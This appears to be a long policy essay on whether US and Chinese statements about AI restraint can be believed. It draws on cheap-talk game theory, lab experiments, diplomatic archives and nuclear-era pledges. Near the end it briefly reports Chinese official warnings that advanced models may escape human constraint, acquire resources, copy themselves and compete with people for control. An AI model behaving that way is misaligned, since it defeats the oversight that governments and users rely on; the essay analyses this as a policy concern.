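
Costless statements are most likely to fail when rivals share a fear of losing control of AI but compete over chips. If Washington warned about frontier systems, Beijing's obvious response would be to train fewer of them. That would also help Washington keep its lead, so Beijing would have reason to doubt the warning. A shared fear of uncontrolled AI may therefore do less to make such statements credible than a smaller shared fear about nuclear launch software.

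Nuclear control and military autonomy are harder to classify. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen covers military decisions in general, so it includes weapons that both sides probably want to automate. A promise about nuclear launches alone would be easier to believe, especially if the government making it openly refused to promise the same for drones. But a government might not admit that its launch-warning systems made mistakes if its battlefield systems used similar software, because the admission would also cast doubt on their reliability.

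If Trager's argument is right, Washington might make its talk about frontier systems more credible by saying that it would accept Chinese progress in chips if Beijing agreed to limits on the most dangerous training runs. A government that cared mainly about its lead would be reluctant to offer that trade, because Beijing might accept.

Several kinds of evidence would show that this sorting is wrong. If either government's ranking of the dangers never changed, even after a serious accident or a terrorist attack, the ranking would probably reflect its biases. If disputes over chips repeatedly blocked talks on nuclear control, the two issues would be more closely linked in practice than they are technically. The technical link would grow if armed forces built launch-warning systems on the general-purpose models that companies sell. The table would instead be too pessimistic about loss of control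 if Washington gave Beijing specific warnings that also weakened the American case for restricting chips, or if Beijing slowed its training after an American warning that it couldn't check.

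## Laboratory experiments on biased advice

The models assume that people lie whenever it benefits them and that listeners take this into account. Since the 1990s, economists have tested this by paying people, mostly students, to play senders and receivers. In the standard design, a computer shows the sender a number that the receiver can't see. The sender sends a message about it, and the receiver then picks a number. The receiver earns most by matching the true number, while the sender earns most if the receiver's pick is too high by a certain amount, called the bias, which both players know.

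*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reports the first test, which used only four possible numbers. According to a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), four senders and four receivers played 12 rounds. As the bias grew, messages became less informative. Receivers also chose the true number less often, although this was clear only between widely separated levels of bias. Having so few numbers made the results hard to interpret, because a receiver who had learned nothing would do equally well by picking 2 or 3. A receiver who picked 2 after hearing "2" might therefore have believed the message or ignored it.

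### Four levels of bias

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, designed a sharper test. The true number was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver could pick any whole number from 1 to 9. The payoffs in points were

Receiver: 110 − 10 × |truth − pick|^1.4

Sender: 110 − 10 × |truth + bias − pick|^1.4

The bias was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4, which is roughly 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 or 0.40 on the 0-to-1 scale of the Crawford–Sobel example. In theory, senders can be fully honest at the smallest bias, can send two distinguishable messages at each of the middle ones, and can communicate nothing at the largest. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 players, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Players switched roles at random, and no two played each other more than once.

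The table gives the correlations between the truth, the message and the receiver's choice. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. Each cell gives the correlation predicted for the most informative equilibrium, followed by the observed one.

| Bias | Truth and message | Message and pick | Truth and pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
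| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

Less information gets through as the bias grows, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But except at the smallest bias, senders tell more of the truth, and receivers rely on them more, than the theory predicts. Economists call this overcommunication, and Blume, Lai and Lim found it throughout the experiments with one sender and one receiver. They mention one exception, a study in which players traded information in a market.

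The gap at the middle biases is smaller than it looks, because the predicted correlations between truth and message assume that a sender reporting a range names a random number from it. The theory doesn't require any particular wording. A fairer measure is how much of the variance in the truth the messages could remove. At a bias of 1.2, a simple linear reading of the messages would have removed 80 percent, compared with 75 percent in equilibrium. At a bias of 2, the figures are 54 and 50 percent. The difference is substantial only at the largest bias, where the figures are 15 percent and zero.

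Receivers didn't make full use of this extra honesty. At biases of 1.2 and 2, their picks followed the truth slightly less closely than the theory predicts. A receiver who ignored every message and always picked 5 would have averaged 71.6 points. Receivers in the experiment did better than that at the three smaller biases, averaging 101.8, 93.5 and 83.7. At the largest bias they averaged 65.8 and would have done better by always picking 5.

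The messages at that bias show what went wrong.

| Message | Times sent | Average truth | Average pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers discounted high claims, but not enough. A sender who said "5" had more often seen a 1 than a 5. Most senders said "9", and among them they had seen every possible number. Of those who said "1", 61 percent were telling the truth. Low claims were therefore more precise than high ones, much as in the Crawford–Sobel model. Cai and Wang calculate that in their longest session, a receiver who interpreted the messages as well as possible would have averaged 76.6 points, about 5 more than one who ignored them. A receiver who believed every message would have averaged 58.2, about 13 less than one who ignored them.

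Senders didn't become less honest with practice. In the longest session, 32 people played 31 rounds at the largest bias and saw the true number after each one. The correlation between the true number and the message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. Cai and Wang also ran a version in which the sender's own information was sometimes wrong. Receivers trusted senders about as much as before, which suggests that they weren't simply deferring to an expert. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese players.

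Players did learn in a longer experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, which ran for 60 rounds and let them see how the whole group of senders had behaved. Cai and Wang report that senders in that study revealed less over time and receivers became less gullible. Public records of senders' behavior may therefore matter more than practice alone.

### Why people say too much

Limited strategic reasoning is one explanation. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who expects to be believed adds the bias to the true number, and a receiver who expects this subtracts it. A sender who expects the receiver to subtract the bias says "9" whatever the true number is, and a receiver who expects that ignores the message and picks 5.

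Cai and Wang sorted the 32 players in their longest session into these types. As senders, 2 told the truth, 8 added the bias and 10 kept saying "9". Another 4 responded well to how receivers actually behaved, and 8 fit no pattern. As receivers, only 3 were believers, while 11 mostly ignored what they heard. Senders who told the truth or merely added the bias revealed more information than the theory allows.

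This explanation fits the data well if the players who fit no pattern were honest and trusting half the time and otherwise chose at random. If they instead split their time between the two simplest types, the calculation predicts too much communication. Another model, in which players judge each other correctly but make mistakes when choosing, produces similar correlations but underestimates senders' earnings. The evidence for limited reasoning is therefore good, but it depends partly on how researchers treat erratic players.

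People may also dislike lying. In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2006) tried to separate the two explanations by recording where senders looked and how wide their pupils were. The true number ran from 1 to 5, and the bias was 0, 1 or 2. Senders almost always told the truth when there was no bias. When there was a bias, they reported the lowest number in only 8 percent of rounds, but their messages were still more informative than theory predicts. Their pupils widened when they lied, and more so for bigger lies.

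Wider pupils can indicate either guilt or mental effort. Wang and colleagues favored mental effort because senders spent only about half as long looking at the receiver's payoffs as at their own. They argued that a guilty sender would want to know how much the lie cost the receiver. That seems reasonable for guilt about harm, but a sender who only dislikes saying false things would not need to look at the receiver's payoffs.

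A later experiment by Daniel Wood suggests that both limited reasoning and honesty contribute to overcommunication. His statistical estimates, as reported by Blume, Lai and Lim, give limited reasoning the larger role. The difference matters for governments because experienced officials should be better than students at working out when a lie will benefit them, so overcommunication due to poor reasoning should shrink. A dislike of lying might survive, and if lying has real downsides for the sender, messages could even be quite informative, as in Kartik's model of inflated language.

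### Senders who want to look better than they are

A promise of AI restraint is more like Sally's job application than a report about a number, because an insincere government wants to pass for a sincere one. Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle tested a game with this problem. A "good" sender wanted the receiver to identify it, and a "bad" sender preferred passing for a good one to revealing itself. In equilibrium, the good sender can't distinguish itself from the bad one.

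When messages had clear everyday meanings, the good sender always got the response it wanted in the last 5 of 40 rounds. Bad senders often made the same claim, but not often enough to stop receivers from believing it. On this evidence, an able Sally might well persuade Rayco, the employer, after all.

In *Do Liars Believe?*, Sheremeta and Shields (2012) studied receivers who had to decide whether to invest. Sender and receiver had the same interests only when conditions were favorable. About 60 percent of senders claimed that conditions were favorable when they weren't, and 67 percent of receivers invested after hearing a favorable message. The claim still carried some information because a large minority of senders weren't willing to lie.

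Gullibility can also make trade look more successful than it is. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers didn't. Letting sellers talk increased sales and overall efficiency, but mainly because buyers believed inflated claims and paid too much. Talking could likewise lead two governments to more agreements, but leave the more trusting one with bad terms.

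### Several issues and several senders

With more senders and issues, players have to find a more complicated arrangement. Lai and colleagues tested Battaglini's arrangement, in which each of two biased senders reports only on the issue where it has no reason to lie. The truth had two parts, each with two possible values, and the players had 50 rounds to work out which sender to trust on which part.

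Two senders did convey more information than one. Blume, Lai and Lim report that honesty was much more common when each sender could talk only about the part on which it agreed with the receiver. This restriction seems to have shown the players which arrangement to use, although in theory it shouldn't matter, because the receiver can ignore everything else a sender says.

Vespa and Wilson made the arrangement harder for players to see. The truth had two parts, each a point on a circle with 360 positions. Players came fairly close to full honesty when each sender agreed with the receiver about one circle. When they agreed about a combination of the two circles instead, full honesty disappeared and senders exaggerated in the directions they preferred. A fully honest equilibrium existed in both cases, but players found it only when it matched the way the experimenters had presented the problem.

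This suggests that negotiators in AI talks shouldn't expect the other side to notice a hidden area of agreement. A meeting only on nuclear launch systems gives officials an obvious subject to be candid about, whereas a general meeting on AI might not. But these experiments don't test whether a single sender will rank several dangers honestly.

A government's statements usually reach its own public as well as its rival. Battaglini and Makarov studied one sender with two receivers and found that adding the second had largely the effect theory predicts. Sometimes the sender was honest in public even though it had reason to lie to each receiver in private. In other cases, the sender could have been honest with the first receiver alone, but not when the second was also listening. So whether a public statement is more believable than a private one depends on what the extra audience wants.

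### Coarse and vague wording

The experiments so far mostly gave senders precise words. Wood added coarse messages, such as "the number is 1, 2 or 3", and found that receivers learned more. This is a little surprising, because senders can already use precise words to convey coarse information. Coarse messages may help because they let a reluctant liar avoid telling the whole truth without saying anything false.

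Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters found that participants used vague statements in place of lies. A leader learned whether the value of a joint project was low, intermediate or high, and then decided whether to contribute. A follower saw that decision before making its own. Both would gain from contributing when the value was intermediate or high, but this worked only if the follower couldn't tell those two values apart.

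When leaders could send only precise messages, those who saw an intermediate value often claimed it was high. When they could also send vague messages, they did that instead. Leaders who saw a high or low value said so, so a vague message revealed that the value was intermediate. Followers failed to notice this, and leaders kept sending vague messages as a result.

Imprecision can also help when nobody is trying to deceive. In an experiment by Agranov and Schotter, a sender who wanted the best total result told two receivers about the game they were about to play. In one of the four possible games, each receiver had an obvious best choice. In the other three, they had to coordinate, and in two of those they disagreed about which outcome was better. Telling them about that disagreement made coordination harder.

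The receivers coordinated better when they heard only that they were in one of the three coordination games. A coarse message that listed the three worked slightly better than the vague word "low". Human senders who could send a coarse message still most often told the exact truth, which made the outcome worse. Two governments that both want human control of weapons but disagree about how to achieve it could similarly do better with a general commitment, at least until they have to decide what it requires.

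### Costless threats

The experiment in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) most closely resembled a conflict between states. A defender faced eight possible challengers in turn. One defender in three was strong and preferred to fight any challenge. The rest were weak and earned 160 points by backing down but only 70 by fighting. Each challenger could see whether the defender had fought or backed down earlier, but not whether the defender was strong.

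Participants first played this game five times without talking. The experimenters then let the defender privately tell each challenger whether it would fight. Later challengers never saw the message, so the defender lost nothing by bluffing. Defenders threatened to fight 91 percent of the time, so the threat should have been almost meaningless.

The threats still deterred challengers at first. Without messages, 83 percent of the first challengers went ahead, compared with 38 percent after a threat. Weak defenders also fought more often at the start when they could make threats, by 16 percentage points on average. The effect on challengers soon faded, and in later rounds a threat made them slightly more likely to go ahead. Tingley and Walter think challengers stopped relying on threats once they could see how the defender had behaved.

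The comparisons involve only 16 challengers and 16 defenders, and the increase in fighting falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Tingley and Walter see little sign that general learning explains the results, but every group played the version without messages first.

Challengers may not have learned anything new about a defender's strength from the threats. In equilibrium, even weak defenders usually fight early challengers to look tough, so early challengers should stay away whether or not they hear a threat. The 83 percent who challenged anyway were making a mistake, and a threat may have drawn their attention to it. Tingley and Walter similarly suggest that defenders show they understand the game by making a threat. States may already know this about each other.

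Promises have also affected behavior in the laboratory more than theory predicts. In theory, a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma should change nothing, but Tingley and Walter cite work by Majeski and Fricks in which players cooperated more when they could talk. In other studies they cite, people contributed more to a common fund after pledging face to face than after pledging anonymously. Their review also includes disappointing results, such as an experiment by Croson, Boles and Murnighan in which people could talk while bargaining. Liars gained in the short term, but the other players punished them later.

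### From students to governments

The finding that communication gets worse as interests diverge probably applies to governments too, since it held with different numbers and payoffs, in different countries, and with partners as well as strangers. But in those experiments, everyone was told the size of the bias. Minozzi and Woon (2016) kept the biases of two competing senders private in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. Washington and Beijing also have to guess each other's motives, so their talks may deteriorate in the same way.

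Overcommunication is much less certain to carry over to governments. Players in Cai and Wang's longest session earned between about $13 and $45, not counting a small fee for turning up. A government might gain or lose far more by lying, and it has intelligence analysts whose job is to doubt what rivals say. Tingley and Walter suspect that leaders vary in skill about as much as students do, but they offer no evidence from leaders. Many laboratory players had the advantage of learning the truth soon after hearing a claim, which governments rarely do.

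Experience could make statements matter more or less. In Tingley and Walter's game, threats mattered most when challengers had no past behavior to judge by. Washington and Beijing know each other well, but neither has much experience of how the other behaves when an AI system fails. Their statements about AI may therefore matter more now than they will after a few incidents.

A small amount of honesty would make restraint statements only slightly informative. Suppose again that Beijing initially puts the chance that Washington is sincere at 60 percent, and that a sincere government always makes the promise. If insincere governments lied only as often as the senders in Sheremeta and Shields's experiment, the promise would raise Beijing's estimate to 71 percent. If nine in ten insincere governments lied, the estimate would rise to 62.5 percent, an increase that would hardly justify leaving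 a weapons program unfinished.

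## Evidence from diplomatic archives and nuclear-era statements

In experiments, economists can measure how much a message changes a student's choice because the student has to pick a number. A government's behavior reveals much less, since a state that backs down after a threat may have believed the threat or may have planned to back down anyway. The state's internal papers can sometimes settle the question. If an ambassador writes home that a talk with the foreign minister has changed his mind, the letter records what he concluded and why.

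### British papers before 1914

Trager's *Diplomacy* (2017) relies on the Confidential Print, a series of papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to its officials, the cabinet and the monarch. From the 1850s the series included nearly every important Foreign Office document, according to the book's chapter *How Perceptions of Intentions Form*. Trager's team of students worked on the data between 2007 and 2014. They went through more than 136,000 pages, according to *Дипломатия, связь и происхождение международного порядка*, a Russian-language lecture on the book from the Open University of Kazakhstan.

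The first of his two datasets covers what British officials concluded about the security plans of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia between 1855 and July 1914. *The Inference Dataset* (2017), an appendix to the book, explains the coding. Each entry pairs one cause with one conclusion, so an event that led to two conclusions counts twice. If officials drew the same inference again, the coders noted the repeat but didn't add an entry. In January 1913, for example, the British ambassador to Russia wrote that the reorganization of the Russian army would make France rely more on Russia. The coders recorded a military cause and the conclusion that France was more likely to cooperate with Russia.

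Trager (2016) reports in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* that about half of the inferences came from diplomatic encounters. Military factors, such as new weapons and the balance of power, accounted for a much smaller share, but military factors became the main source when states were fighting.

The second dataset covers 955 demands, offers and assurances that other European powers made between 1900 and 1914, 83 percent of them in private. The figures here come from another lecture on the book, the Open University of Kazakhstan's *Статистический анализ дипломатической коммуникации*. The coders looked for evidence that a British observer believed a statement's content more after hearing it than before. Sometimes a document recorded the change directly, but more often the evidence was that officials proposed an action or altered their plans because of what they had heard.

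About three-quarters of private threats and offers passed this test. Public threats passed more often, at 89 percent, and 68 percent of them produced a nearly certain judgment, compared with 48 percent of private threats. Private offers, however, changed beliefs more often than public ones. A promise of AI restraint is more like an offer than a threat, so these results slightly favor making it privately.

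When one power offered another concessions, British officials often concluded that it was preparing to act against a third, even though they expected it to keep its word. Washington might similarly accept that a Chinese offer on AI safety was genuine but worry about how Beijing planned to use the goodwill.

Shared interests mattered in a small group of 36 private statements in which a power backed a weaker state, its protégé. Nearly 90 percent of the statements affected observers' calculations when the two states' interests were closely aligned, compared with fewer than half when they weren't. This pattern resembles Crawford and Sobel's result but doesn't test it directly, because their result concerns the interests shared by speaker and listener rather than by speaker and protégé.

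According to the Open University of Kazakhstan's lecture, Trager couldn't test whether larger demands are more credible. The evidence for that claim comes from individual cases. In 1859, for example, Austria rejected a plan to stand down at the same time as Piedmont and insisted that Piedmont go first. The British ambassador concluded that there was no hope of compromise.

### What the papers leave out

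The reviews in *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020) praise Trager's book but raise several doubts about this kind of evidence. Anne Sartori points out that officials write to win arguments and impress their superiors, and may not know why they reached a conclusion. She also notes that Foreign Office staff are more likely to report what they learn through diplomatic channels. The finding that half of all inferences came from diplomacy may therefore partly reflect Trager's use of Foreign Office papers, and War Office papers might have given a different figure.

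Todd Hall worries about signals that left no trace because officials ignored them. He also suspects that European diplomats before 1914 understood each other unusually well because they shared rules and expectations. Marcus Holmes observes that most of the cases involve intentions over the next few days, weeks or months, whereas a promise of AI restraint would have to hold for years. In his reply, Trager largely accepts these points and agrees that stated reasons may be rationalizations and that what officials left unsaid may matter as much as what they wrote.

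Another problem is that governments choose when to speak. In Trager's own model of threats, a state keeps quiet when it fears the response. The archive contains only statements that some government thought worth making, so the three-quarters figure doesn't show what statements would have achieved on the occasions when governments kept quiet. Routine assurances that changed nobody's mind were also probably less likely to appear in the papers circulated to the cabinet. Both kinds of selection could make talk look more effective than it was.

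The coding also does not record whether the British were right, so an observer who believed a lie counts the same as one who believed the truth.

Some papers reach researchers only after officials have chosen or edited them. Trager's sources include the "blue" and "white" books that the government presented to Parliament. Comparable books that governments published in 1914 were highly selective, according to History Today's *New Light on British Foreign Policy*. Trager reduces this problem by adding a much larger collection of documents that the other published volumes left out. Later files are also incomplete. In *FCO Records*, historians at Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) wrote that officials normally kept only about 40 percent of the files in a series and destroyed the rest.

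Other countries' archives could show whether the British were typical. In *Public and Private Information in International Crises*, Boussalis, Chadefaux and colleagues (2022) assembled French diplomatic cables from 1871 to 1914, but used them to forecast France's military disputes rather than to study how a particular statement changed someone's mind.

### Words and actions over Berlin

Katagiri and Min (2019) studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, a dispute between nuclear powers. They used more than 18,000 declassified documents to compare Soviet private statements, Soviet public statements and the White House's assessments of Soviet intentions week by week. Material actions shaped American perceptions more than any diplomatic communication did. Private messages were more precise than public ones, even though theory usually treats public statements as harder to back down from and more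 credible. Katagiri and Min explain these findings by the volume of information policymakers receive, which makes it hard for them to find the real signals.

Katagiri and Min measure something different from Trager, which is why their findings seem to conflict. Trager examines whether a statement led an official to some conclusion, while Katagiri and Min examine what moved the White House's overall view of the Soviet threat. An official can take a statement seriously, and even change a plan because of it, while his government remains about as worried as before. For AI, the government's overall view matters more, because a small change in belief won't persuade it to slow a weapons program.

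Leaders and their analysts may also react differently to the same statement. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, an article by Yarhi-Milo, argues that leaders sometimes ignore costly signals and give more weight to vivid, personal information. Intelligence agencies concentrate on the adversary's weapons. A promise made to a president at a summit could therefore persuade him but not his analysts.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

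Nuclear rivals that shared a fear of catastrophe have made several costless statements of restraint. Some of the most specific concerned a moratorium on nuclear tests. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. Both countries kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. On August 22, the United States, through President Eisenhower, offered "to withhold further testing on its part of atomic and hydrogen weapons" for a year from the start of talks on October 31, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Britain made a similar offer.

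The 1958 nuclear test moratorium had no treaty or inspections, and the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union could have withdrawn at any time. But the pledge ruled out a specific act, and rivals could detect a large explosion from far away. The Soviet Union tested on November 1 and 3, after the talks had begun. American monitors detected the tests, and within days Eisenhower announced that the United States was no longer bound by its pledge but would keep it for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing.

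The pledge helped both sides interpret what they saw. A few months without a Soviet test might otherwise have meant only that Soviet scientists were busy analyzing their last series. Under the pledge, a test would be a clear breach, and each month without a test was weak evidence that Moscow was willing to wait.

The nuclear testing moratorium was weak evidence because both sides had other reasons to stop. They had just finished large test series, and people around the world were frightened of radioactive fallout, so whoever resumed first would be unpopular. Monitors also couldn't reliably detect small underground explosions. In the summer of 1961, an American panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found that secret Soviet tests were feasible, but had no evidence of whether any had taken place. What counted as a test was also open to interpretation. During the moratorium, Los Alamos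 carried out dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the American government didn't count as weapons tests.

The pledge also became looser. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it wouldn't test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and Moscow later used French testing to justify its own. In July 1961, Khrushchev told Soviet scientists to prepare a new series of tests. The Soviet government announced the decision publicly at the end of August and set off the first explosion on September 1.

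In March 1962, after referring to "secret preparations", President Kennedy said that Americans now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". But in June 1963 he promised that the United States wouldn't test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. This pledge also lacked inspectors, but it covered tests that rivals could detect from a distance. That August, the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

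### Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985

On November 21, 1985, after their first summit in Geneva, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that neither side would seek military superiority.

The first sentence did little to limit what either government could do, since neither had to give up a weapon, a war plan or the option of using nuclear weapons first. It did make some claims harder to state publicly. Early in Reagan's presidency, Pentagon planning documents had referred to prevailing in a nuclear war, and an American official who repeated this in public would now be contradicting the president. The promise about superiority was more restrictive as written, but each government already described its own build-up as an attempt to catch up.

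Gorbachev could have learned little from the words themselves. Reagan had used the same sentence in a radio address in 1982 and in his 1984 State of the Union address, and Soviet leaders had made similar statements. The joint text showed that the two leaders were willing to make the statement together, which may have helped officials who wanted further talks.

Later records show that much distrust remained. In October 1986, Reagan offered to share his planned missile defenses with the Soviet Union so that the defenses wouldn't threaten it. According to the records of their meeting in Reykjavik, Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share equipment for oil drilling or dairies. East German archives contain reports, continuing into 1989, from a KGB program that watched for signs of a Western surprise attack. A bureaucracy can keep a program going long after its leaders lose interest,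 but the reports give little reason to think the Geneva sentence had ended Soviet distrust.

The two countries' conduct was also mixed. The United States kept developing missile defenses, and in late 1986 it deliberately exceeded the limits in SALT II, an arms agreement it had signed but never ratified. In 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated their shorter- and intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and allowed inspectors on each other's territory. By May 1988, Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

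Reagan's view of Soviet intentions had clearly changed, but the treaty, the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's reforms at home explain this better than the Geneva statement does. His personal meetings with Gorbachev probably also mattered, as Yarhi-Milo's argument would suggest. The statement may have made the next meeting easier to arrange, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the summit where the leaders agreed on it.

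A Soviet nuclear test moratorium from the same period shows that a promise can fail to persuade a rival even when the rival can check that it is kept. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration kept testing and dismissed the offer as propaganda, arguing that the Soviets had just completed their own tests. The moratorium lasted until February 1987. Americans could see that Gorbachev was keeping his word but thought he was giving up little.

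### Five governments in 2022

On January 3, 2022, the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also declared that nuclear weapons should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war, and that none of theirs were aimed at each other or at any other state.

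Outsiders can't check the claim about targets, even though it sounds specific. A crew can also load new targets into a missile within minutes. The part about deterring aggression allows nearly any threat, since a government can always say it is deterring somebody.

Russia invaded Ukraine less than eight weeks later. Vladimir Putin warned outsiders that interfering would bring consequences they had never seen, and on February 27 he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. He could present both steps as deterrence, so neither plainly broke the statement. In August, Britain, France and the United States called on Russia to return to the statement's principles. They could quote it as a standard, but Russia disagreed about what it required. China's arsenal also kept growing, from more than 400 warheads in the Pentagon's 2022 report to more than 600 by mid-2024.

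The five governments' internal papers on the statement are still closed, so we can mostly only guess what each learned from the others. It was probably not much, since Biden and Putin had already repeated the 1985 sentence together in June 2021. The timing suggests that the five were speaking largely to other countries. A conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states without nuclear weapons usually press the five to disarm, had been due to open on January 4, until the organizers postponed it only a few days before that date.

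### Why AI promises are harder to check

A year without a visible breach is stronger evidence of sincerity when rivals are better able to detect breaches. In the earlier example, Beijing starts out 60 percent sure that Washington is sincere. Suppose a sincere Washington always keeps its promise for a year, while an insincere one has a 50 percent chance of breaking it. If Beijing would notice any breach, a year in which it sees none raises its estimate to 75 percent. If it would notice only half of breaches, the estimate rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75), or about 67 percent. If it would notice none, the estimate stays at 60 percent. The 1985 and 2022 statements are close to this last case because they forbade so little that there was hardly any breach to notice.

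Most promises about AI would be difficult to check in the same way. A satellite can photograph a data center, but it can't show which model is running there, how engineers tested it or whether a person has to approve its decisions. Patell and Guest's warning about secret systems applies here too. In 1963 Kennedy narrowed the promise to what the other side could see. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a limit on building very large data centers, but these also run ordinary commercial services, so both governments would give up far more than a few nuclear tests.

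AI restraint also involves more actors than the nuclear test moratorium did. Only three states had tested nuclear weapons when the moratorium began, and a single newcomer was enough to give Moscow an excuse to resume testing. Private companies in several countries build advanced AI, and once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall every copy. A government might keep its own promise and still be unable to ensure that everyone under its jurisdiction complies.

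The gain from leading may also be larger in AI. By 1985, each superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a first strike, and a better warhead wouldn't have changed that. A lead in AI could bring commercial income, military advantages and help in building the next generation of systems, so falling behind for a year might do much more harm. These gains matter less for a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but that promise would be about as hard to verify as the 2022 claim about targets.

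## How much fear of uncontrolled AI the United States and China share

The United States and China would have reason to believe each other's warnings about AI if both feared losing control of it much more than they valued a lead. But most of the evidence for that fear is their own statements, so the argument can easily become circular, with the statements used to prove the fear that is supposed to make them credible. A government that wants its rival to slow down will say it is afraid whether or not it is. Better evidence comes from what governments give up, what they require of their own companies and what they tell their own officials, though governments know that rivals also read their laws and journals and may write them with that in mind.

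### Turning fear and rivalry into a bias

Suppose again that Washington knows the danger from AI, θ, and that Beijing then chooses how far to restrain its own development, y. Both run from 0 to 1. Write w for the weight Washington puts on Beijing's restraint matching the danger, and g for Washington's competitive gain if Beijing goes from no restraint to a complete stop. Washington's payoff is

−w(θ − y)² + g·y

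An extra bit of Chinese restraint helps Washington as long as 2w(θ − y) + g is positive, so the level it likes best is

y = θ + g/(2w).

If Beijing would match its restraint to the danger, the bias is b = g/(2w), where g is what a complete Chinese stop is worth to Washington and w is what Washington would lose from the worst mismatch, such as China doing nothing about an extreme danger. In the Crawford–Sobel model, a single costless message conveys nothing once b reaches 1/4, so Washington can inform Beijing only if g is less than half of w.

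The values of g in this table are invented, and w is 1 throughout.

| Competitive gain g | Bias b | Most messages possible | Share of Beijing's uncertainty (variance) removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0% |

The value of b depends only on the ratio of g to w. If a year of rapid progress made uncontrolled AI twice as frightening and a lead twice as valuable, b would stay the same, and the two governments would find it no easier to believe each other.

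Beijing's ambitions widen the gap between the restraint it wants and the restraint Washington wants. Suppose g is 0.1, and Beijing puts the same weight on matching the danger but loses 0.1 by stopping completely. Beijing then chooses a level of restraint 0.05 below the danger, while Washington wants one 0.05 above it. The bias doubles to 0.10, which allows two messages instead of three.

The formula also assumes that Washington loses something when Beijing is too cautious. Without such a loss, Washington's warnings would not be believable, however large w is. Patell and Guest mention one possible loss when they note that other countries would benefit if American AI helped eradicate diseases. The same would be true of Chinese AI, but this seems a small consideration next to military and commercial rivalry.

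### Chinese evidence of fear

The strongest Chinese warning so far appeared on November 16, 2026, in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026, in Chinese), Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

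The essay is better evidence than a toast at a summit because party officials read Qiushi. But foreign analysts read Qiushi too, and the essay came out three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Qiushi's website repeated the passage on November 27, eight days after the meeting, so the editors probably didn't mean it only for the American delegation.

The warning about survival takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also criticizes unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls, and blames them for the distrust that delays joint work on military AI and risk assessment. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and leaving industry room to experiment. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down, which makes the warning slightly more credible, because a government using fear to hold back American labs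 would presumably have asked them to stop. But the warning also supports China's case against chip controls.

Chinese regulators were addressing the risk of uncontrolled AI well before the 2026 summits. In September 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China oversaw a safety framework that didn't rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and said users should have the final say over what an agent decides. That August, a Foreign Ministry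 official said China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

These rules are better evidence than the essay because Chinese companies have to spend time and money following them. They suggest that officials take loss of control seriously as an engineering problem. But they cover how companies build and supervise their systems, and a company could follow all of them while training more powerful models as fast as it liked. The planned law could be stronger evidence if it limited training, but Beijing might want such a law mainly to control fraud, protect jobs or enforce censorship.

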